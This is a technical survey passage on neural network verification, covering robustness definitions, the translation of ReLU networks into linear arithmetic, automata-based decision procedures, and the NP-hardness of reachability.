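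*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) addresses the more general problem of minimising a weighted sum of the softmax outputs when each score has its own interval. The exact minimum lies at a corner of the box formed by these intervals. This is because raising one score while the others stay fixed moves the sum steadily towards that label's weight, so each score can move to one end of its interval without increasing the sum. Sorting the n labels by weight leaves only n + 1 of the 2^n corners to check, because at the minimum the labels with small weights have their highest scores and those with large weights have their lowest.

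Even this exact answer can be far from the network's true value, because separate intervals ignore how the scores vary together. Let u range from 0 to 1, and let the scores be u and u + 1. The margin is always 1, and the winner's probability is always about 0.731. The intervals are [0, 1] and [1, 2], which also allow both scores to equal 1, so the best lower bound they can give on that probability is 0.5. *Vertex-Softmax* names such correlations as one kind of information that any tighter bound would have to use. For a requirement on the label or confidence of a ReLU classifier, it is therefore better to bound the margins directly. Transformers, the networks behind language models, use softmax in their inner layers, where the actual probabilities matter, so verification cannot leave it out.

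### Robustness at one input and over a whole region

Robustness around a given input x0 is called local. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, write it as

for all x: if |x − x0| ≤ ε, then N gives x and x0 the same label.

With x0 = (0.5, 0.5) and ε = 0.5 in each coordinate, this is the label requirement of the running example. The obvious way to cover more than this one box is to let both inputs vary over a whole region:

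for all x, x' in the region: if |x − x'| ≤ ε, then N gives x and x' the same label.

Almost no useful classifier satisfies this global version. On the box [0, 2] × [0, 2], the running example changes its label where the larger coordinate passes 1.25. The points (1.2, 0) and (1.3, 0) have labels 2 and 1, and for any smaller ε there is a closer pair with different labels. Any region without gaps that contains two labels also has a counterexample for every ε. Two points with different labels can be joined by a chain of points in the region, each within ε of the next. Some two consecutive points in the chain must have different labels, so a network satisfies the property on such a region only if it gives the entire region one label.

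Bollig's robustness formula can have this problem, depending on the set R from which x comes. The formula is a list of local requirements if R is a finite set of training images, but the formula fails if R is a box that the decision boundary crosses.

The 2024 paper by Athavale and colleagues repairs the global version by requiring invariance only where the network is confident:

for all x, x': if |x − x'| ≤ ε and N's confidence at x exceeds t, then N gives x and x' the same label.

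Confidence is usually low near a boundary, so a confidence threshold excludes the unavoidable label changes there. In the running example, changing each coordinate by at most ε changes the margin by at most ε, so a point keeps its label if that label leads by more than ε. For ε = 0.5, the requirement holds over the whole plane with a threshold of 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), about 0.622.

The 2026 paper argues that this is still too strict. Suppose a small change to a picture of a dog turns "dog, 95%" into "cat, 60%". If the system passes every answer below 80% to a person, the mistake does little harm. The paper proposes a symmetric version, which forbids different labels only when the confidence exceeds t at both x and x'. In the running example, two points that violate this version must lie on opposite sides of the boundary, each with a lead of more than ln(t/(1 − t)). This halves the required lead,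 which lowers the threshold to about 0.562 for ε = 0.5.

The difference matters on larger networks too. Athavale and colleagues (2026) tested a network with 561 inputs and 500 hidden neurons that recognises activities such as walking from sensor readings. With ε = 0.01 and a threshold of 0.9, their tool proved the symmetric version in about 11 seconds but reached its two-hour limit on the original version. The timeout doesn't show whether the original version is false or just harder to prove.

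Other repairs change the labels, the outputs or the inputs:

- A classifier can return "no answer" when its two highest probabilities are too close, and the requirement then makes an exception for these inputs. This is similar to a confidence threshold, but makes the exception part of the system's behaviour.
- The requirement can limit how fast the scores change and leave labels out. In the running example, no score changes by more than the largest change in a coordinate, and this remains true at the boundary. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) takes global robustness with two parameters, ε and δ, as its main example of a requirement that relates several runs.
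- Fijalkow (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks: Specifying Global Robustness using Generative Models*, proposed testing robustness on the many realistic inputs that a generative model can produce. If the model moves continuously from one label's images to another's, the walking argument applies to its images as well, so such a definition has to tolerate some failures or treat the labels separately.

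A confidence threshold also works for equivalence between networks. Removing weights from a network nearly always shifts its decision boundaries slightly, so the smaller network will label some inputs differently from the original. Teuber and colleagues therefore require the same label only where the original network has a confidence of at least t.

A high threshold can make any of these requirements almost meaningless, because a network that never reaches it satisfies them automatically. In the 2024 experiments, Athavale and colleagues trained a network on COMPAS, a data set used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend, and checked whether ethnicity could change its answer. At a threshold of 0.99, the solver still found a counterexample. At 0.999, it proved the network fair after almost three hours, but the proof only covers pairs in which the network is more than 99.9% confident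 about one of the defendants.

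## Translating networks into linear real arithmetic

The formulas in the last two sections use N(x) for the network's output on input x. A decision procedure for arithmetic can only handle operations such as addition and comparison, so the network has to be written in those terms. This is always possible for a ReLU network, and an algorithm can then decide any requirement written in first-order logic with linear arithmetic, including those that combine "for all" with "there is".

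### The logic and its atom for networks

Linear real arithmetic allows formulas to add variables, compare them and multiply them by constants, but not to multiply two variables. Bollig defines it with two rules:

- a term is a·x, b, or the sum of two terms, where x is a variable and a and b are rational constants;
- a formula is t1 ≤ t2, "not φ", "φ or ψ", or "there is an x such that φ", where t1 and t2 are terms and φ and ψ are formulas.

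Everything else is an abbreviation. "For all x, φ" stands for "there is no x such that not φ", and t1 < t2 stands for "not t2 ≤ t1". A formula whose variables are all bound by quantifiers is a sentence, which is either true or false. A formula with free variables describes the set of values for those variables that make it true. For example, "0 ≤ y and y ≤ 1" describes the interval from 0 to 1.

Bollig's neural network logic has the same rules and one additional kind of basic formula, or atom:

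N(x1, …, xm) = (y1, …, yn).

An atom for a network N is true exactly when N maps the values of the x's to the values of the y's. A formula can contain several such atoms, for the same network or different ones, so it can express requirements on two runs or two networks without a doubled network.

Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2024), in *Query languages for neural networks*, arrive at much the same logic from database theory. They treat a formula with free variables as a query and the set it describes as the answer. They call the language black-box because a query can refer to the function the network computes but not to its weights. Their full language also allows products of variables, but they consider the linear part expressive enough for many practical queries. They caution only that many applications need a distance between inputs. The usual Euclidean distance involves squares, which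 linear arithmetic lacks. Bollig's robustness formula instead uses the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate, which linear arithmetic can express by treating positive and negative differences as separate cases.

### Removing the network layer by layer

To translate the atom, take a single neuron with inputs x1, …, xm. If it has no activation function, one equation describes it:

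y = b + a1·x1 + … + am·xm.

If it applies ReLU, the formula introduces a variable z for the pre-activation and then distinguishes two cases:

there is a z such that z = b + a1·x1 + … + am·xm, and
either (z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and y = z).

The formula for a layer is the conjunction of the formulas for its neurons. To connect two layers, the translation assigns a variable to each value passed between them, joins the two layers' formulas with "and", and existentially quantifies the new variables. Repeating this step covers a network of any depth.

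In the running example, N(x1, x2) = (s1, s2) becomes:

```
there are z1, z2, z3, h1, h2, h3 such that
    z1 = x1 − x2   and   z2 = x2   and   z3 = −x2
and ((z1 ≤ 0 and h1 = 0) or (z1 > 0 and h1 = z1))
and ((z2 ≤ 0 and h2 = 0) or (z2 > 0 and h2 = z2))
and ((z3 ≤ 0 and h3 = 0) or (z3 > 0 and h3 = z3))
and s1 = h1 + h2 − h3
and s2 = 1.25
```

Each weight of the network appears once in the formula, and each hidden neuron adds two variables and one "or", so the formula's length is polynomial in the size of the network. Choosing one side of each "or" gives one activation pattern. The formula for an ACAS Xu network therefore represents 2^300 patterns with 300 two-way choices instead of listing them.

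A network computes exactly one value at each neuron, so for each input, exactly one choice of the other variables satisfies the formula. If a requirement contains a negated atom, negating its translation directly would turn "there are hidden values" into "for all hidden values". Because the network's output is unique, Bollig can instead write "N(x) is not y" as "there is a y' such that N(x) = y' and y' ≠ y".

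One can also go the other way and move a formula into the network, as Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, prove. Suppose a query asks for an input at which 0 ≤ s1 ≤ 1. Two more ReLU neurons and a new output compute

−ReLU(−s1) − ReLU(s1 − 1),

which is 0 if both inequalities hold and negative otherwise. The query now asks whether this single output can be at least 0. Negation produces strict inequalities such as s1 < 0, and for these the construction adds an input ε, restricted to values above 0 and up to 1, and requires −ε − s1 ≥ 0. The enlarged network grows only in proportion to the original network and the formula. A tool that can only compare one output with a constant can therefore handle every query built from linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not", provided that it accepts the condition ε > 0.

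### Eliminating quantifiers

The translated formula contains only linear arithmetic, and Bollig proves that every such sentence is decidable. One way to decide it is quantifier elimination, which replaces a formula with an equivalent one without quantifiers. For a sentence, this leaves only comparisons between constants, such as 1 < 2.

Take the formula

there is a z such that x < z and z < y.

If such a z exists, then x < y. Conversely, if x < y, the midpoint of x and y is such a z. The formula is therefore equivalent to x < y, which does not contain z.

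The general rule is called Fourier–Motzkin elimination. Solving each inequality for z gives lower and upper bounds on z. A suitable z exists exactly when every lower bound is at most every upper bound, or strictly less if either of the two inequalities is strict. If there is an equation for z, substituting it into the other constraints eliminates z instead. When the formula is a list of alternatives, the rule applies to each separately. "For all z" has to be rewritten as "there is no z such that not" before the rule applies.

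The rule can compute the exact set of values that score 1 in the running example takes on the box [0, 1] × [0, 1]. The query is "there are x1 and x2 in the box such that s1 = y", with y free. On the box, h2 equals x2 and h3 is 0, so only the two cases for h1 remain.

If h1 is inactive, then x1 ≤ x2 and y = x2. The lower bound on x1 is 0 and its upper bounds are 1 and x2, so eliminating x1 leaves 0 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x2. Substituting y for x2 gives 0 ≤ y ≤ 1.

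If h1 is active, then x1 > x2 and y = x1. Substituting y for x1 gives 0 ≤ y ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 and x2 < y. Combining the lower bound on x2 with each of its upper bounds eliminates x2 and gives 0 ≤ 1 and 0 < y, so this case covers 0 < y ≤ 1.

Together the cases give 0 ≤ y ≤ 1, which proves the output bound and is also the exact set of reachable values. For a larger ReLU network and a region bounded by linear inequalities, the reachable set is always a finite union of polyhedra (sets with flat sides). *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) relies on this fact.

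Now suppose we ask whether score 1 takes every value from 0 to 2 as the input ranges over the box. After the elimination above, this reads

for all y: if 0 ≤ y ≤ 2, then 0 ≤ y ≤ 1,

or, rewritten, "there is no y such that 0 ≤ y ≤ 2 and (y < 0 or y > 1)". In the alternative with y > 1, the lower bounds on y are 0 and 1 and the upper bound is 2. Since 0 ≤ 2 and 1 < 2, such a y exists and the answer is no.

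### Deciding sentences with automata

Bollig proves decidability by another method, which goes back to the logician Richard Büchi. It represents a real number as an infinite word: a sign, some binary digits, a point and infinitely many more digits. Some numbers can be written as several words. For example, +110.1000… and +110.0111… both represent 6.5, just as 1 and 0.999… are the same number in decimal notation. Leading zeros give further variants. To represent several numbers at once, the method writes them on parallel tracks with their points aligned.

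A Büchi automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads an infinite word from left to right. It accepts the word if it can pass through one of its final states infinitely often. One such automaton can check addition. Here are the tracks for 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5:

```
x:  + 0 . 1 1 0 0 …
y:  + 0 . 1 1 0 0 …
z:  + 1 . 1 0 0 0 …
```

The automaton reads from left to right, but carries move from right to left, so its state must record whether the next column has to produce a carry. In the column before the point, 0 + 0 yields 1 only with a carry from the right. The next column, 1 + 1, produces that carry, but its result digit is 1 only if it also receives one. The column after that produces the carry without receiving one, and all later columns are zero. Two states are enough for positive numbers, and a few more handle signs and different ways of writing the same number.

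Other automata check whether one track is at most another, or whether it equals a given constant. Multiplication by a constant reduces to doubling and adding, since 5x = 2·2x + x. For fractions the method uses whole-number multiples on both sides, so that x = (2/3)·y becomes 3x = 2y. The automaton then grows along with the formula:

- for "φ and ψ", intersect the two automata;
- for "φ or ψ", take their union;
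- for "there is an x such that φ", delete the track of x, so that the automaton has to guess its digits;
- for "not φ", take the complement, which accepts exactly the number tuples that the old automaton rejected.

Deleting a track can leave an automaton that accepts a number only when it is written with extra leading zeros. In "there is a z such that z = 8x", for example, x = 1 requires z = 8, which is 1000 in binary, so the aligned word for x is 0001. Once the track of z is deleted, the automaton accepts 0001 but not 1, although both represent the same number. The construction therefore adds the versions with fewer leading zeros to the words the automaton accepts.

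A sentence has no free variables, so the final automaton has no tracks. The sentence is true exactly when this automaton accepts at least one input. A search of the automaton's states can check this in time proportional to its size.

This method extends easily to integers, because a number is an integer exactly when the digits after its binary point are all 0 or all 1. A requirement could then restrict pixels to whole numbers from 0 to 255. Linear real arithmetic can express that restriction only by listing the values.

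*Verifying And Interpreting Neural Networks using Finite Automata* (Sälzer, Alsmann and colleagues, 2022) builds the automaton for a ReLU network directly, without going through a formula. The automaton for ReLU has a constant number of states, but the one for multiplying by a constant c can be exponential in the number of bits of c. Combining the automata for all neurons multiplies their sizes, so the automaton for the whole network has up to 2^O(S) states, where S is roughly the number of bits in all the weights and biases. With 300 neurons and only two states for each, the product would have about 10^90 states, although simplification might remove many of them.

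Sälzer and colleagues call their construction "conceptual rather than practical" and give bounds on its size instead of measurements. They also prove that the exponential growth is unavoidable unless P = NP. Checking whether an automaton accepts anything takes polynomial time, so if the automaton could also be built in polynomial time, an NP-hard verification problem could be too. The automaton represents everything the network does and can be combined with other automata. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* uses these automata for a network that repeatedly steers a physical system. For one class of systems, the resulting procedure eventually confirms that the system reaches a given set of states if it does, but may run forever if it doesn't.

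### Where the growth comes from

Fourier–Motzkin elimination removes a variable by comparing each of its p lower bounds with each of its q upper bounds, which produces pq new inequalities. Eliminating one variable can turn 100 inequalities into 2,500, and eliminating a second can bring the total to about 1.6 million. Many of them are redundant, but the procedure has to detect which ones. Each switch between "there is" and "for all" also requires negating the formula and rewriting it as a list of alternatives again, which can make it exponentially longer.

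With automata, the computationally demanding combination is deleting a track and then taking the complement. After the deletion, an automaton may have several possible moves at each step, because the missing digits could have any value. It accepts if any sequence of moves succeeds, so its complement must accept exactly when none does. The standard method is to record all the states the automaton could be in after each step. For ordinary automata on finite words, this turns n states into as many as 2^n. Ten states can become 1,024, and another round of deletion and complement can turn those into 2^1024, which is more than 10^308. Each switch between "there is" and "for all" could therefore add another level to a tower of exponents.

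The actual bound is much lower. Boigelot, Jodogne and Wolper showed, according to Bollig, that formulas of this logic need only weak deterministic automata, in which the current state and input determine the next state, and which are far easier to simplify. Klaedtke then proved that the size of the smallest such automaton is at most doubly exponential in the length of the formula, however often the quantifiers alternate. Bollig takes such results as a sign that the automata method may run well in practice, and several software libraries implement it for arithmetic.

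The logic can also grow in several directions:

| Real arithmetic with | Decidable? | Known upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| addition | yes | automata of doubly exponential size |
| addition and a test for integers | yes | automata of triply exponential size |
| addition and multiplication | yes (Tarski) | doubly exponential time |
| addition, multiplication and a test for integers | no | – |
| addition, multiplication and exponentiation | unknown | – |

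Most requirements in the previous sections do not need these procedures in full, because their counterexample queries contain only existential quantifiers ("there is"). Deciding formulas in this existential fragment is NP-complete.

### Surjectivity and injectivity

A network is surjective if it can produce every output. One might want this of a controller, for example, to be sure that it can use the full range of its actuators. In Bollig's logic the requirement is

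for all y, there is an x such that N(x) = y.

Injectivity means that different inputs always give different outputs:

for all x, x', y: if N(x) = y and N(x') = y, then x = x'.

Injectivity matters when someone has to recover a network's input from its output. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) mentions this need in generative models and inverse problems.

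A counterexample to injectivity is easier to check than one to surjectivity. A network is not injective if two different inputs produce the same output, and anyone can confirm such a pair by running the network on both. For score 1 of the running example, (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.2) are such a pair. A counterexample to surjectivity is an output that no input produces, and confirming it requires ruling out every input, which is itself a verification problem.

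On the whole plane, score 1 is surjective, because setting x1 and x2 both to y gives the value y. Quantifier elimination gives the same result. In the case x2 ≤ 0 and x1 ≥ x2, the score is x1, so x1 = y and the query becomes "there is an x2 such that x2 ≤ 0 and x2 ≤ y". There are no lower bounds on x2 to compare with these upper bounds, so the formula is true for every y.

Froese and colleagues avoided the alternation for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. The output changes continuously, so it takes every value if it is unbounded in both directions. Far from the origin, the biases do not affect whether it is unbounded, and without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. The network is therefore surjective exactly when its version without biases takes both a positive and a negative value, and checking this requires only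 two "there is" questions. Score 1 has no biases, and its values at (1, 0) and (−1, −1) are 1 and −1, so it is surjective. Froese and colleagues have no such criterion for two or more outputs. They suspect that the problem is then complete for the class Π2P, which consists of "for all, there is" problems and probably contains harder ones than NP does.

The translation also shows that deciding injectivity is in coNP for deep ReLU networks, which their paper leaves as an open question. They prove that the problem is coNP-complete for a single layer, meaning that its negation is NP-complete. For any number of layers, "there are two different inputs with the same output" translates into an existential sentence of polynomial size, and deciding such sentences is in NP.

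Explanations of individual decisions also lead to alternating quantifiers. Sälzer and colleagues consider sets of features that are sufficient for an output, which means that the output stays the same as long as these features keep their values. Checking one given set only requires "for all". Asking whether some set of at most k features is sufficient puts a "there is" in front, and they propose trying the sets of a given size one after another. The full logic can ask this in a single sentence with a variable b_i for each feature, which is 1 if the feature belongs to the set and 0 otherwise:

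there are b_1, …, b_m, each 0 or 1 and with a sum of at most k, such that
for all x: if x_i = r_i wherever b_i = 1, then N(x) = N(r).

Here r is the input whose output needs explaining. The sentence replaces a long list of checks, but no known procedure decides it quickly. Sälzer and colleagues cite a proof that the problem is complete for Σ2P, the counterpart of Π2P with the quantifiers in the opposite order.

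### Sigmoid, tanh and Tarski's open problem

All of this depends on ReLU being piecewise linear. Isac and colleagues studied networks that may also use three smooth or partly smooth activation functions:

- the sigmoid σ(z) = e^z / (1 + e^z);
- the hyperbolic tangent tanh(z) = (e^(2z) − 1) / (e^(2z) + 1);
- NLReLU, a logarithmic version of ReLU, defined as τ(z) = ln(ReLU(z) + 1).

These networks are easy to translate into real arithmetic with multiplication and exponentiation. For example, y = σ(z) becomes y·(1 + e^z) = e^z. An algorithm for deciding statements in this arithmetic would therefore verify all these networks. Whether such an algorithm exists has been an open question since the 1950s, known as Tarski's exponential function problem.

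Isac and colleagues also proved the converse, that an algorithm for verifying these networks would solve Tarski's problem. The main step is to express the natural logarithm with the three activation functions. For x ≥ 1 it is simply τ(x − 1). For x between 0 and 1, they combine three values:

- σ⁻¹(x) = ln(x) − ln(1 − x);
- 2·tanh⁻¹(x) = ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x);
- τ(x) = ln(1 + x).

Subtracting the second line from the first and adding the third leaves ln(x). A formula can express the inverse functions by introducing a variable a with σ(a) = x. The logarithm can then be used to define multiplication, since for positive numbers a·b = c holds exactly when ln(a) + ln(b) = ln(c), and other signs can be handled as separate cases. Exponentiation is the logarithm with its two variables exchanged. Formulas that seem to contain only sums and networks can therefore express all of real arithmetic with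 exponentiation.

Leaving out "for all" makes the problem much easier for ReLU networks, but it doesn't help with decidability here, because Isac and colleagues prove the equivalence for ordinary verification queries, which contain only "there is". They use Macintyre and Wilkie's result that an algorithm can rewrite every formula about real arithmetic with the function exp(1/(1 + x²)) using only "there is". Deciding the rewritten formulas would be enough to settle Tarski's problem.

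The converse relies on NLReLU, which few networks use. For networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, a solution to Tarski's problem would still give a verification algorithm, but such an algorithm might exist even if real arithmetic with exponentiation is undecidable. *Verisig* (2018) proves that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, under mild assumptions on their weights. It also notes that the general question is connected to Schanuel's conjecture, an unproven statement in number theory.

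The difficulty comes from requiring an exact answer. Isac and colleagues point out that deciding whether an output can reach a threshold to within a tolerance ε is NP-complete for both sigmoid and ReLU. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) reports a similar result for a robust version of verification with sigmoid, tanh and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. For exact verification, it cites proofs by Wurm that several other activations, including arctan, make the problem at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

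## Why checking is NP-hard, and which cases are easy

Most counterexample queries use only the quantifier "there is", so they avoid the complexity of the full logic, but they are still hard in the worst case. Specifically, the reachability problem is NP-complete. In this problem, we are given a ReLU network with rational weights and biases, a list of linear inequalities on its inputs and another on its outputs, and we must decide whether some input satisfies the first list while the network's output satisfies the second.

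NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length. An NP-complete problem is in NP and is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore yield one for all of them. Nobody has found such an algorithm in more than fifty years, and most researchers believe none exists.

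A requirement holds when the answer to its counterexample query is "no", so deciding whether requirements hold is coNP-complete. (The class coNP contains the problems of NP with "yes" and "no" exchanged.) A violated requirement always has short evidence, but unless NP and coNP are the same class, which few researchers expect, some true requirements have no proof of polynomial length in any format that a program can check quickly.

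### A guessed pattern and one linear program

To show that reachability belongs to NP, one has to say what the evidence for a "yes" is. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, use an activation pattern. Suppose someone claims that score 1 of the running example can reach 1.25 on the box [0, 2] × [0, 2], and offers the pattern "h1 and h2 active, h3 inactive" as evidence. The checker writes down what this pattern implies, together with the two regions:

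- x1 − x2 ≥ 0 and h1 = x1 − x2;
- x2 ≥ 0 and h2 = x2;
- −x2 ≤ 0 and h3 = 0;
- 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 2;
- h1 + h2 − h3 ≥ 1.25.

The list no longer contains an "or", so linear programming, the standard method for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints, can decide in polynomial time whether all the constraints have a common solution. In this example, (2, 0) is a solution. The evidence is one bit per hidden neuron, and the output region is reachable exactly when at least one pattern of bits passes the check. If the query has a strict inequality such as s1 > 1.25, the checker can require s1 ≥ 1.25 + t, maximise t, and test whether the maximum is above 0.

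*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017), which first stated the theorem, proposed using the input itself as the evidence. The checker would run the network on a guessed input x and check the output. But the paper gave no limit on the length of x. A real number can have infinitely many digits, and even a fraction might need exponentially many, in which case the checker could not read it in polynomial time. The activation pattern avoids this problem because its length is known in advance.

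It also makes the original idea work. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), a longer version of their earlier paper, shows that for a given pattern, only a linear program with rational coefficients remains, and if such a program has an optimal solution, it has one of polynomial length. A violated requirement therefore always has a counterexample that is short enough to write down.

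### Building a network from a logical formula

The other half of the theorem is that reachability is at least as hard as every problem in NP. To prove this, it is enough to translate one known NP-complete problem, usually 3-SAT, into reachability. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses with "and", and each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula true.

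The translation gives the network one input r per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A clause with the variables r1, r2 and r3 becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − r1 − r2 − r3).

If all three are 0, the clause outputs 1 − 1 = 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the clause outputs 1. For a negated variable, the network uses 1 − r in place of r. One output adds up the clause values, so it equals the number of clauses exactly when all of them are true.

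However, the inputs are real numbers, and linear inequalities can't restrict r to the two values 0 and 1, because any list of linear inequalities that allows both also allows everything in between. The intermediate values ruin the translation. With every variable set to 0.5, each clause has a sum of 1.5 inside the ReLU and outputs 1, so even an unsatisfiable formula would appear to be true. The network therefore needs another small component, or gadget, for each variable:

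ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5.

The two ReLU terms add up to the distance between r and 0.5, so the gadget outputs 0 exactly when r is 0 or 1. The query then requires every gadget to output 0.

Take the formula "(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c)". Its clauses become

- C1 = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c);
- C2 = 1 − ReLU(1 − (1 − a) − (1 − b) − c) = 1 − ReLU(a + b − c − 1).

The query is whether some input gives C1 + C2 = 2 while all three gadgets output 0. Four inputs illustrate the possible outcomes:

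| a, b, c | C1 | C2 | C1 + C2 | Each gadget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.5 |

The first row is a solution to the query, so setting a to true and the other variables to false satisfies the formula. The last row has the right sum, but it violates the gadgets' constraints.

A formula with n variables and m clauses becomes a network with 2n + m hidden neurons, which a program can construct quickly. A fast algorithm for reachability would therefore decide 3-SAT quickly, and with it every other problem in NP. These networks also make good test cases, because one can choose formulas already known to be satisfiable or unsatisfiable. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) includes a category of them in its benchmark.

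Katz and colleagues had the same plan but a faulty gadget. For a small constant ε, they used

ReLU(ε − r) + ReLU(r + ε − 1)

and claimed that for r between 0 and 1, the output lies between 0 and ε exactly when r is within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange point out that the output lies in that range for every r between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.1, for example, r = 0.5 gives 0. The gadget excludes nothing, so setting every variable to 0.5 would again make every formula look satisfiable. Katz and colleagues corrected the gadget in their 2021 journal version, in a slightly different way. According to Sälzer and Lange, that version still lacks the limit on the length of the guessed input. Neither gap ever put the theorem itself in doubt.

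### Hardness in very small networks

One might hope that the hard cases need an unusual architecture. They don't. Sälzer and Lange reduce the construction to one hidden layer and a single output by adding up the distances from 0.5 and subtracting a penalty for each false clause. For the formula above, the output is

|a − 0.5| + |b − 0.5| + |c − 0.5| − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) − ReLU(a + b − c − 1),

where each absolute value stands for two ReLU neurons. On the cube in which a, b and c range from 0 to 1, this output can never exceed 1.5, and it reaches 1.5 only if all three variables are 0 or 1 and both penalties are zero. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable exactly when the output stays below 1.5 on the cube. This is an output bound on a box, the same kind of requirement as in the running example.

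Restricting the connections does not help either. Reachability stays NP-hard if every ReLU neuron has only one input, because the output constraints can encode the clauses instead by requiring r1 + r2 + r3 ≥ 1. It also stays NP-hard if all weights and biases are limited to zero, one positive number and one negative number, whatever those two numbers are. Sälzer and Lange conclude that no restricted class of networks is likely to be both useful and easy to check.

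The shape of the input region is not to blame. In their 2024 paper, Froese and colleagues prove that checking an upper bound on a single output is coNP-hard for networks with one hidden layer, whatever the region, as long as it contains a small ball. They start from a graph whose edges have positive or negative weights. The problem of dividing its vertices into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight is NP-complete. They then build a network with one input x_i per vertex and the output

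the sum over all edges of w_ij · (ReLU(x_i − x_j) + ReLU(x_j − x_i)),

which adds up each edge's weight times the distance between its two inputs. If the inputs are 1 for one group and 0 for the other, the output is the total weight of the edges between them. Froese and colleagues show that the output is positive somewhere exactly when some division has a positive total. The network has no biases, so halving an input halves the output. If there is a positive output anywhere, there is one arbitrarily close to the origin, and adding suitable biases moves this point into any region with room for a small ball.

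The same result shows that deciding surjectivity for these networks is NP-complete. A network is surjective only if it outputs both positive and negative values once its biases are removed. Finding a nonzero output, if one exists, takes polynomial time, but finding another of the opposite sign is as hard as the graph problem.

### What makes a case easy

Without ReLU, a network is a single affine function, and the query can be answered by solving one linear program. The same is true if every neuron is stable over the region, because only one activation pattern is possible. If k neurons are not stable, solving at most 2^k linear programs is enough, so for any fixed limit on k, the running time is polynomial in the size of the network. Sälzer and Lange prove this for networks with a bounded number of ReLU neurons, and the same argument applies if the network also has stable ones.

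A single linear program can find the smallest value of an output if every weight after the first hidden layer is zero or positive. The program replaces each h = ReLU(z) with the two inequalities h ≥ z and h ≥ 0, which allow h to be too large but never too small. Larger values of h can't lower the output, so the smallest output under the inequalities is also the smallest output of the network. This method doesn't work for an upper bound, because the inequalities don't limit how large h can be.

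Checking is also easier when the network is shallow and has few inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that lists all regions on which the network is affine. It goes through the layers in order, splits each region where a neuron of the next layer switches on or off, then solves a linear program on every region. With n neurons per layer, d inputs and L hidden layers, the number of regions grows at most like n^(dL), which is polynomial in n if d and L are fixed.

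Even a polynomial number of regions can be too many to check. In an ACAS Xu network, the 50 neurons of a layer can divide the five-dimensional input space into at most 2,369,936 regions, so the six layers allow up to about 10^38 regions. That is far fewer than the 2^300 (about 10^90) conceivable patterns, but a computer solving a billion linear programs per second would still need more than 10^21 years to check them all.

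Froese and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can keep d out of the exponent of n, even for one hidden layer. This rules out running times such as 2^d · n², which would grow exponentially with the number of inputs but stay manageable at any width for a controller with five sensors. Problems that can be solved in such times are called fixed-parameter tractable. If deciding 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables, as is usually conjectured, any algorithm needs an exponent that grows in proportion to d, so listing the regions is close to the best possible.

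Their proof starts from a graph whose vertices have k colours. The problem is to choose one vertex of each colour so that every two chosen vertices are joined by an edge. However many vertices the graph has, the network has only one input per colour, whose value represents the chosen vertex. Each vertex gets a number from a set such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, in which no two pairs have the same sum. The sum of two inputs therefore identifies a pair of vertices, and a single hidden layer can check whether an edge joins them. The largest output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the required vertices exist and at least 1 lower if they don't.

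Depth can be just as costly. With no limit on the number of layers, deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard even for a network with a single input. A simple example shows how one input can produce so many cases. The function

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5)

rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0.5 to 1. Applying T twice gives two such peaks, and applying it k times gives 2^(k−1). With k = 30, the network has 60 hidden neurons and more than a billion affine pieces on the interval from 0 to 1.

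Surjectivity is easier to check for networks with a single input. Whatever the depth, it is enough to run the network without its biases on 1 and −1 and check that the outputs have opposite signs. With two inputs and unlimited depth, the problem is NP-hard.

Deciding whether a single ReLU layer is injective is coNP-complete but fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs, d. The layer is injective exactly when, in every region, the weight vectors of the active neurons determine all d input coordinates. The algorithm in the 2024 paper by Froese and colleagues searches for a region where they don't. At each step it considers at most d + 1 neurons as the next active one, and after at most d steps it has either found such a region or the active neurons determine all the coordinates. For five inputs, the search has at most about 6^5 = 7,776 branches, even if the layer has thousands of neurons.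 The 2025 paper proves, under the same kind of assumption, that this advantage disappears with a second hidden layer.

### Approximate answers

A rough bound on the largest output is often enough for verification, but estimating that output to within any factor, even 1,000, is also NP-hard. A network without biases outputs 0 at the origin, so its largest output over a region containing the origin is either 0 or positive. An estimate within any factor of the true value must be 0 in the first case and positive in the second, so it would decide whether the output is ever positive.

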